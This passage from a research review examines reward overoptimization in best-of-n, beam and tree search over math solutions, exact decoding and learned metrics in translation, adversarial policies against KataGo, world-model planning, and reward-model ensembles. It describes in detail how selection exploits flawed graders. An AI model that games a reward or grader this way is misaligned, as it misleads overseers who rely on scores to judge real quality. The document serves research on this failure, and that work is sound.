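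How an experiment scores mistakes can therefore affect whether it shows true reward leveling off or falling. Benchmarks usually give a wrong answer zero, the same score as no answer. That is reasonable for comparing models but not for software that controls a bank account, and it hides the kind of harm Turner's argument is about.

The false positive rate climbed steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could find no intuitive reason for the difference.

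### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution that matches the answer key may still contain bad reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step and reject any that had the right answer but a serious flaw in the argument. They tested general-purpose Llama models and mathematical Qwen models, with up to 256 solutions per problem.

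One of the problems came from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps it would need to take, carried out none of them, and still stated the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the correct answer on about 23% of problems.

Accuracy generally rose with n by both measures, but the accuracy confirmed by people stayed below the accuracy measured against the answer key. True reward rises, though by less than the proxy suggests, which is the mildest of the three outcomes. Neither more sampling nor guiding the search step by step with a process reward model closed the gap.

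Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning inflated coverage more than they inflated best-of-n. By the answer key, coverage was far above best-of-n, but the gap was much smaller when people checked the reasoning. So in some cases where reward models seemed to miss a correct solution, the base model had not written one. The size of this effect depends on the problems. Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions with matching answers to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in 96. Wang and colleagues found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems, and more common in general models than in mathematical ones.

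On hard geometry problems, the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer can be large. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) used 441 problems, nearly all of which a specialized solver had failed to solve. A single attempt by their base model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained further on geometry, was right 24.2% of the time. At least one of 16 attempts was right on 68.9% of the problems, but a vote weighted by a trained verifier picked the right answer on 38.0%. The vote did especially badly when the right answer appeared only once or twice among the 16.

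Yue and Qu then took 195 problems for which the base model had found the right answer. For each problem, they picked one solution that reached that answer, favoring those the verifier scored highly. They used a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, to check whether the steps followed from the given facts, without indicating which answers were correct. It accepted 12 of the 195 solutions, rejected 181 and marked two as uncertain. People who reviewed 20 of its verdicts agreed with all of them.

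The verifier in this experiment was trained only on whether final answers matched the key, so its training did not directly favor sound arguments over lucky ones. The result comes from small models working on problems that were mostly too hard for them. None of the models that generated solutions in Yue and Qu's study had more than 14 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, so neither study shows how often the strongest current models reach right answers by bad arguments.

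## Experiments with tree search and beam search

With the same amount of sampling, beam search and most kinds of tree search apply much stronger selection pressure than best-of-n does. They can also discard a good solution before the base model has finished writing it.

### The cost of choosing at every step

If each solution has ten steps, best-of-8 on whole solutions samples 80 steps and, by the formula for best-of-n, moves at most 1.2 nats from the base model. A greedy search, which is beam search that keeps only one partial solution, can use the same 80 steps to choose the best of eight at every step. Each of the ten choices can add 1.2 nats, for a total of up to 12. Best-of-n would need about 460,000 whole solutions to move that far.

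*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves the general bound. If the search picks the best of b candidates at each of T steps, then

KL divergence ≤ T × (log b − (b − 1)/b)

The distances moved at each step add up because the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The system in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) selects among blocks of 16 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The bound on the total is 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16. Moving that far by choosing among whole answers would take about three trillion draws.

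Searching over T steps with b candidates at each step also raises the limit on how much likelier any one solution can become, from b to b^T. With eight candidates and ten steps, the limit rises from 8 to about a billion. How close a search comes to this limit depends on where the exploit lies. If an exploit appears in one in a million of the base model's solutions and consists of a single, very rare last step, the search returns it on at most eight prompts in a million, just as best-of-8 does, because it draws only eight last steps.

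The other exploit is a habit, such as restating the problem in confident language. The base model does this in one step out of four, and the exploit works only if the habit appears in all ten steps. If the grader always gives a higher score to a step with the habit, the search finds such a step among its eight candidates 90% of the time, so it completes the exploit on about 35% of prompts. Best-of-8 still returns it on only about eight prompts in a million. Step-by-step selection is most dangerous when the grader repeatedly rewards the same small flaw.

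### Overoptimization on easy problems

Snell and colleagues found early signs of this in 2024. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse at the largest budgets.

They then sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, but best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search remained more accurate than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

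Their explanation is that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies the irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On harder problems, the base model rarely writes a correct solution on its own, so the verifier's guidance helps more than it hurts.

Some of the search's outputs fit this explanation. A few solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others consisted of only one or two steps. These look more like exploits than the wrong answers in the best-of-n experiments did, because they have recognizable features that the verifier seems to overrate. Snell and colleagues gave examples but did not count how often such solutions occurred.

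Lookahead search generally did worst. The paper treats this as further evidence of exploitation, since lookahead is the most powerful of the three methods. But it also uses the most compute per solution. Looking three steps ahead takes four times as much, so with the same total compute the search can follow only a quarter as many solutions. That could explain the poor result without any exploitation.

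The verifier also had to suit the base model. Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on human judgements of steps that GPT-4 had written, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected that PaLM's steps were too different from GPT-4's, so they trained a new verifier on PaLM's solutions.

### Pruning away the right answer

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws independent solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter base models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and on MATH. One verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and another evaluated whether each step was correct.

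With one finished solution per problem, search was ahead on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, search with the step verifier led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, but it had fallen behind by the time there were 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the outcome verifier lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. "Unfamiliar" means the training data for the base model and the verifiers contained no problems of that level.

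| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

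These figures measure coverage, so the verifier doesn't have to choose a final answer, and the losses can't come from a bad choice at that stage. The search must have discarded partial solutions that would have led to the right answer. The solutions it keeps also tend to share their early steps, so one early mistake can spoil many of them. When solutions are generated independently, a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others.

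The search sampled eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept, so producing 32 finished solutions meant generating roughly eight times as much text as sampling 32 independently. Repeated sampling therefore beat the search at 32 solutions with far less computation, and the search's lead at one solution is less impressive than it looks.

The difference in metrics also explains an apparent conflict with Snell and colleagues, who found that search did the most damage on easy problems. They measured the accuracy of the final answer rather than coverage. On hard problems, repeated sampling may produce one correct solution in 32 attempts, which counts fully toward coverage but is of little use to a system that can't identify it.

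Yu and colleagues attributed 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome verifier to selection. At some step in these searches, at least one partial solution could still have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked every such solution too low to be kept. On MATH, the researchers had the base model complete each partial solution 16 times and counted it as workable if any completion reached the right answer, even by luck.

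### A small comparison across 23 problem sets

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of the returned answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its matching process reward model.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
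| Beam search, keeping four partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy search, best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Coverage of eight independent solutions | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search generated many more tokens than best-of-8 but were not significantly less accurate, a result closer to a tie than to a collapse. Raising the number of candidates in the greedy search from 6 to 20 hardly changed its accuracy, although for a ten-step solution this would raise the upper bound on KL divergence from about 10 nats to about 20.

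The verifier was less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 did best when it used only each solution's last score. The Monte Carlo tree search also used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it ranked highest among the tree searches. By contrast, a search that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, and stopped at the first finished solution, got 46.0%.

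The tree searches also produced solutions with fewer steps than best-of-n did. This resembles the overly short solutions in the PaLM experiments, though a shorter solution can be better.

This study used only eight solutions and one pair of models, so it provides little evidence about heavy search or other verifiers. Larger base models don't necessarily do better with beam search. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply with more than two beams, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from extra beams.

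### How errors build up over many steps

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model mathematically how a search loses the right path. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. In their model, the verifier's score is the partial solution's true value plus a bounded bias and a normally distributed random error. The errors are independent across candidates and have the same standard deviation σ for every candidate at a given step.

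Suppose that v of the candidates are viable and d are dead ends. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before the random errors. For any cutoff λ, the chance that the highest score belongs to a dead end is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^d]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first factor is the chance that the errors of all viable candidates stay below λ. The second is the chance that at least one dead end has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to overcome the largest lead. If both happen, a dead end wins.

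With two viable candidates, six dead ends and Γ = σ, the bound is about 17%. If the viable candidates are equally good and the dead ends equally bad, the exact chance of choosing a dead end is about 39%. A greedy search that faced the same choice at each of ten steps would end on a viable path only 0.7% of the time, compared with 86% if Γ = 3σ. Small improvements in a verifier can therefore make a large difference over a long solution.

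This theorem describes how often search fails, but it doesn't show that search is worse than no selection. In the example with Γ = σ, choosing each step at random would stay on a viable path only once in a million attempts, so even the very noisy verifier helps a great deal.

Noise can still make step-by-step search worse than best-of-n if early scores are less reliable than final ones, as Cinquin and colleagues found. A greedy search can't undo an early mistake. Best-of-n avoids this problem by scoring only finished solutions.

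Joo and Klabjan don't think independent noise describes all of a verifier's errors. Similar partial solutions may get similar undeserved scores, in which case the search can fill all its places with versions of the same mistake. Their remedy, maximin search, keeps the set of m partial solutions that maximizes

(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of their pairwise similarities)

The similarities range from 0 to 1, and the sum includes each solution's similarity to itself and counts every other pair twice. The constant B represents how large the shared errors might be. If the verifier's errors vary smoothly, so that similar solutions have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have, and the method picks the set with the highest guaranteed value.

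The square root is √4 = 2 for two nearly identical solutions and √2, or about 1.41, for two unrelated ones. With B = 0.5, the search selects the unrelated pair unless its total score is at least 0.29 lower.

Tests of the method used two small base models and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The results below are the percentage of correct answers at a budget of 64.

| Base model and problems | Best-of-64 | Ordinary beam search with the verifier | Maximin search |
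|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

At budgets of 16 and 64, maximin search beat best-of-n on these two benchmarks by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary search, but this is a relative gain and depends heavily on two AIME competitions of 30 problems each. On one of them, a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling.

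The researchers also added random noise to the verifier's scores on 100 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do for such verifiers, noise of that size would hide most of the differences between them. Much of maximin's accuracy would then come from keeping varied solutions rather than from the scores.

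### Where tree search does better

The table already includes cases where search beats best-of-n. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, even ordinary beam search did slightly better than best-of-n on both benchmarks. At a budget of 16 it did slightly worse on both, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, write that Monte Carlo tree search is consistently more accurate than best-of-n, but their own experiments compare it with beam search. On 500 MATH problems, tree search scored 75.3% and beam search 72.9% with a Llama model, and 88.3% and 87.1% with a Qwen model. On a set of 40 competition problems, tree search was 5 percentage points ahead with both models, a difference of two problems.

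The largest gain comes from protein design. *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026) uses 57 design tasks to compare tree search with a greedy search that has the same evaluator and possible moves. As the budget rose from 5 to 100, the success rate went from 47% to 63% for greedy search and from 56% to 88% for tree search. Both searches received feedback from the evaluator, so the difference shows the value of being able to return to earlier alternatives. Whether tree search would beat 100 independent designs remains untested by this comparison.

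*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports a pilot study of 40 workflow-planning tasks in which using the reward to guide tree search gave no statistically significant improvement. The search tended to return to finished plans it had already scored instead of finding new ones. The base model already produced a correct plan for most of the tasks, which left little room to improve.

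The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) identifies the quality of the process reward model as the main condition for success. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this by running the same beam search with two graders, a trained process reward model and perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the base model, and lower values are better. They used three base models of about 7 billion parameters and 5,975 questions from ten subjects.

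With the process reward model, keeping four partial solutions instead of sampling one raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. With perplexity as the grader, Qwen gained 0.1 points, Llama lost 5.4 and Mistral lost 3.9. So the search procedure did not cause the losses. But the widest search considered only 16 candidates at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how far one could optimize against the process reward model before accuracy stopped improving.

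### Exploits or amplified noise

A search can fail because it amplifies the grader's random errors or because it finds features that the grader consistently overrates. Only the second failure resembles what Turner warned about. Random errors would mostly waste the search's effort, but a stronger search is more likely to find a consistent error.

Dalal and colleagues explain their results by noise alone. In their model, one candidate is correct and the other n − 1 are wrong, the correct one is better by Δ, and all scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ. They estimate that search stops helping beyond about

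n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ = σ, that is fewer than three candidates. But with 16 candidates, the correct one would still win about 26% of the time in this model, compared with 6% for a random choice. Noise of this kind can't make search worse than a single random sample, so if the losses under perplexity are real, the scores must have been biased toward wrong steps, for example because fluent but mistaken text scored well. The losses are uncertain, though, since they are less than twice their standard errors.

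Noise plays a part. In one subject where search with perplexity had done worse than single samples, Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections and found that the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of them. Many of those choices were probably close to random. They also found cases where the search chose a wrong solution with a higher score than a correct single sample. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a search that selects for high scores will nearly always end with a higher score than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right.

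The best evidence for consistent errors comes from Yu and colleagues. They replaced the outcome verifier's strict ranking with a random draw that favored higher scores. At the most random setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. Yet this draw kept at least one workable partial solution more often than the strict ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both sets of unfamiliar problems.

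To produce this result, the verifier must have overrated whole groups of similar dead ends, or made larger errors on dead ends than on good steps. If its errors had been independent and equal in size, the top-ranked candidates would have been the ones most likely to be workable. As the number of candidate first steps rose to 256, the verifier became only slightly better at keeping a workable one, and in some cases became worse. This also suggests that the errors were not independent and equal, because a larger pool should then have helped steadily.

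Such errors count as exploits, even though the base model has no information about the verifier's flaws. This supports Shah's view that selection can do harm regardless of what performs it. It also fits Turner's expectation that an unmotivated generator will make ordinary mistakes, since the search produced dead ends, padding and truncated solutions rather than texts that manipulate their reader. However, a verifier for school mathematics may offer few opportunities for manipulation.

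Researchers could separate the two explanations by rewriting winning solutions without changing their mathematics and scoring them again. If a high score was a random error tied to the exact wording, it should usually fall toward the scores of similar solutions. If it came from a feature that the verifier consistently overrates, it should stay high until the rewriting removes that feature, and adding the feature to other solutions should raise their scores. The repetitive endings from the PaLM experiments would suit this test well because an experimenter could delete the repeated steps, or add them to a correct solution, without changing the answer.

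## Search against learned evaluators in translation, board games and control

The experiments described so far sampled at most tens of thousands of answers per question, a tiny part of what a language model could write. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) instead searched every string a machine translation model could produce for the one it rated most probable. For more than half of their test sentences, the most probable string was empty.

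### The most probable translation

There are too many possible translations to list, but each added word makes a translation less probable. The search can therefore discard a partial translation and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, and it makes an exact search slow but possible.

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German. The BLEU scores in the table measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

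| Search | BLEU | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping ten partial translations | 30.3 | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 51.8% |

Beam search did well partly because it failed at its stated task. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, traced the problem to two ordinary features of training. One is label smoothing, which deliberately makes the model less sure of each correct word. The effect on each word is small but adds up over a sentence. In their German–English model, the human translation had an average log probability of −0.40 per word without smoothing and −0.51 with it, or −8.0 and −10.2 over 20 words. The empty string scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so smoothing was enough to put it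 ahead of a 20-word human translation.

The other cause is that the same end-of-sentence symbol closes translations of every length. The symbol appears so often in training that the model gives it some probability even at the start of a translation. When Shi and colleagues used a different symbol for each length, the share of empty outputs in a wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most-probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 10^−30, while each bad text has a probability of 10^−13. A full search returns a bad text, although sampling would produce one only once in a trillion draws. Bad training examples can't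 explain every case, because Shi and colleagues removed all empty translations from their German–English training data and the model still produced them. But they may help explain why the problem also occurs in general language models. Yoshida and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts.

Small samples seldom contain the empty string. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found it among 1,000 sampled translations for 7.2% to 29.1% of ordinary test sentences, and where it appeared, it did so only 1.2 times on average. Even at 29.1%, it makes up about 0.035% of draws. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so best-of-100 scored by the model's probability would return the empty string for at most 3.5% of sentences.

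Exact search can give good results once a length constraint removes the model's worst flaw. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their search on about half of the sentences, allowing only translations of the same length as the beam search output. Exact search and beam search then both scored 37.0. Yoshida and colleagues also fixed the length, at up to 12 word pieces, and found that the most probable translations were nearly always fluent and relevant. These results are evidence against the idea that maximizing a score over a vast space must find an exploit. However, they come from short texts and a narrow task, and LLaMA-7B had other flaws, such as repeating the prompt.

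### Choosing translations by a learned metric

The score in those experiments was the model's own probability, which nobody had trained to judge quality. Translation researchers also have graders that resemble reward models, such as COMET and MetricX, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Some versions need only the source sentence and the translation, so picking the highest-scoring translation is ordinary best-of-n. Others compare the translation with a human one. A new sentence has none, so the system compares each candidate with all the others and picks the one with the best average score, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

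Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this kind of selection to expose a metric's faults. They drew 100 translations per sentence between German and English and selected among them with two versions of COMET. In one example, the selected translation had a musician leaving his band in 1980 instead of 1970. Of all the numbers in the sources and selected translations, 7.2% were genuine errors with one version of COMET and 16.6% with the other, compared with about 4.5% for two older metrics that only count matching words or letters. Often, most of the candidates had the right number, so the selection had picked out the mistakes. Retraining COMET on artificial examples of such errors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

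In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used such metrics to choose among 128 translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and people marked the errors in the chosen translations for six language pairs. Choosing by a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, and in four combinations of metric and language it did significantly worse.

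The selected translations tended to be fluent but less accurate. On Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either of two metrics gave a translation in which the seller doesn't have it in stock. That translation scored low on two other metrics, which suggests why combining metrics helped. When Kovacs and colleagues selected the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics, people found the results significantly better than those of greedy decoding.

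Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that newer models are fluent without selection. If so, the same grader can help with a weak base model but be useless or harmful with a strong one. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for candidates from recent systems in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. Given eight translations, learned metrics picked the one people had rated highest 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The best language-model judges, which compared the translations in pairs, picked it 22% of the time for Chinese and 37% for Russian.

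Checking the winners with a second metric doesn't solve the problem. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting by one metric also inflates the scores of related metrics, probably because the metrics are trained on similar data and share faults. The organizers of a yearly translation competition therefore warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose their translations, and said that a human evaluation would replace it. A gold reward model could mislead in the same way if it overrates the same answers as the proxy.

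### Why search works in Go

Programs that play Go search much harder against a learned evaluator, and this makes them far stronger. KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that it plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the best-known discovery by such a program, AlphaGo's "Move 37", which went against centuries of conventional wisdom and changed how people play.

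KataGo's developer adapted its training method from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The program plays against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose its moves. When a game ends, the rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the value output to predict that result and the policy output to imitate the search's choices. The improved network guides the next round of games.

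The search improves on the network's first estimate because it looks at positions several moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to judge. It also looks for the opponent's best replies. If a move seems good only because the network's first estimate missed a reply, the move's average score falls once the search reaches that reply.

Training also corrects many of the errors that search would otherwise exploit. If the network overrates a type of position, the search steers games toward it. The program then loses more of those games than it predicted, and the losses become training examples. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, the process reward model stayed the same no matter how often the search exploited its errors.

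### An opponent that looks for the faults

This correction applies only to positions that occur in self-play. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, though even amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by leading KataGo into positions where a large group of stones forms a ring, which KataGo's network badly misjudges. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until just before it lost the group. More search helped, but not much. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

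In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses by training new attackers against each defended program. The first defense came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the weak positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, to see whether the old network's design caused the weakness.

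| Defense | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known weak positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a cheaper attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the cheaper attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

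The first two defenses worked well against the attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. But it hadn't learned the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The defenses did make attacks require more computing power. The attacker in the table that used less computing power needed less than 5% of the defender's, but that attacker nearly always lost once the defender searched more deeply.

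The Go results support Turner's view that a search's target matters. KataGo's training used about seven times as much computing power as the adversary's but did not remove the fault. The adversary, which was rewarded for beating this specific network, found it. Shah could answer that the adversary selected in a part of the game that self-play had neglected. But training to beat KataGo led it to that part of the game, so the target and the kind of selection are hard to separate in this case.

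### Planning through a learned model of the world

A robot's planner often relies on a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal. Even when the goal is clear, the prediction may be wrong. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls such planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In its example, a planner controls a chemical reactor through three valves. The optimized plan changed the valves abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from what the model had predicted.

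Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how this develops as the search continues. In one of their tasks, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally does this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran each round's plan in a simulator on 148 problems.

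Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept improving throughout. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans was real. By round 20 only 44% was, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems the planner had solved at some point.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

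Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small second network to infer from the predicted states which actions would have produced them. The planner penalizes any plan whose actions don't match. Since the model predicts one state for every five actions, the network can infer only the sum of those actions from two successive states, so the check compares sums. The check raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added only 0.2% to the planning time. Penalizing plans on which five world models disagreed gave 61%, and stopping the search at the best round gave 56%.

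Heavy search was not always harmful. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none.

### What separates success from failure

In the translation and control experiments, search found faults in the learned evaluators even though no opponent was looking for them. This fits Shah's view that strong selection against a flawed grader is enough to find its faults. But Go programs search at least as hard and benefit from it in ordinary play, so the amount of search can't be the whole explanation either.

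One difference is that the planner in the wall task can also stop after 10 rounds, act, observe where the agent actually ends up and plan again. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and the second raised the total to 88% with the same faulty world model. This works only if the agent can still try again after its first mistake. Best-of-n has a similar advantage when a program can run the selected code and report an error, but usually not when it selects advice that a user will act on.

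Retraining also helps if the new labels are correct. When Tian and colleagues trained the world model further on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%. The same training on the original labels gave 42% on a smaller set of problems. This comparison is the closest to a controlled test in the three fields, because the planner and the task stayed the same. Go programs get correct labels from the rules at the end of every game. To get correct labels for a reward model, a developer would have to keep asking people to judge the answers that selection favors, including those with suspiciously high scores.

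Even correct labels protect only against faults that the search has already reached. KataGo was constantly retrained on reliably judged games, but it played only against itself, so neither side had much incentive to enter the positions it misjudged. Similarly, a reward model's good record with an ordinary base model is weak evidence of how it would perform if the base model learned to optimize for the score.

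## Experiments with stronger graders and gentler selection

If best-of-n fails only because its graders are weak, better graders should stop the failures. Turner was skeptical of the repairs readers were most likely to suggest. In the appendix to the first essay and in the comments below it, he argued that they add complication without removing the cause, since the actor would still look for plans that the grader overrates. An ordinary base model doesn't look for such plans, so a repair that he rejects for a capable agent may still work in best-of-n.

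### Several graders at once

One commenter suggested training several graders from different starting points and choosing plans that score well and that the graders agree on. Turner replied that none of the graders would have the goal the developers care about, so one part of the system would still be trying to trick the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea on best-of-n. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version in which they reversed a quarter of the labels. They trained five proxies from one pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. They then selected answers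 by the average of the five scores, by the lowest of the five, or by

average score − λ × variance of the five scores

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, scoring each answer with several proxy reward models. It found no overoptimization when it used the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. The plain average worked with clean labels but led to overoptimization with noisy ones. One proxy that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average but not the lowest score. At the largest n, the ensembles beat a typical single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

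Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained most of their graders on human preferences. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained models five times each, so they could build ensembles of five graders with either shared or separate pretraining. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single grader, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble, and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble.

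When Eisenstein and colleagues used the graders for reinforcement learning, failures appeared that ensembles did not prevent. The share of chat answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. The graders in each ensemble overrated the same features, so combining their scores didn't help.

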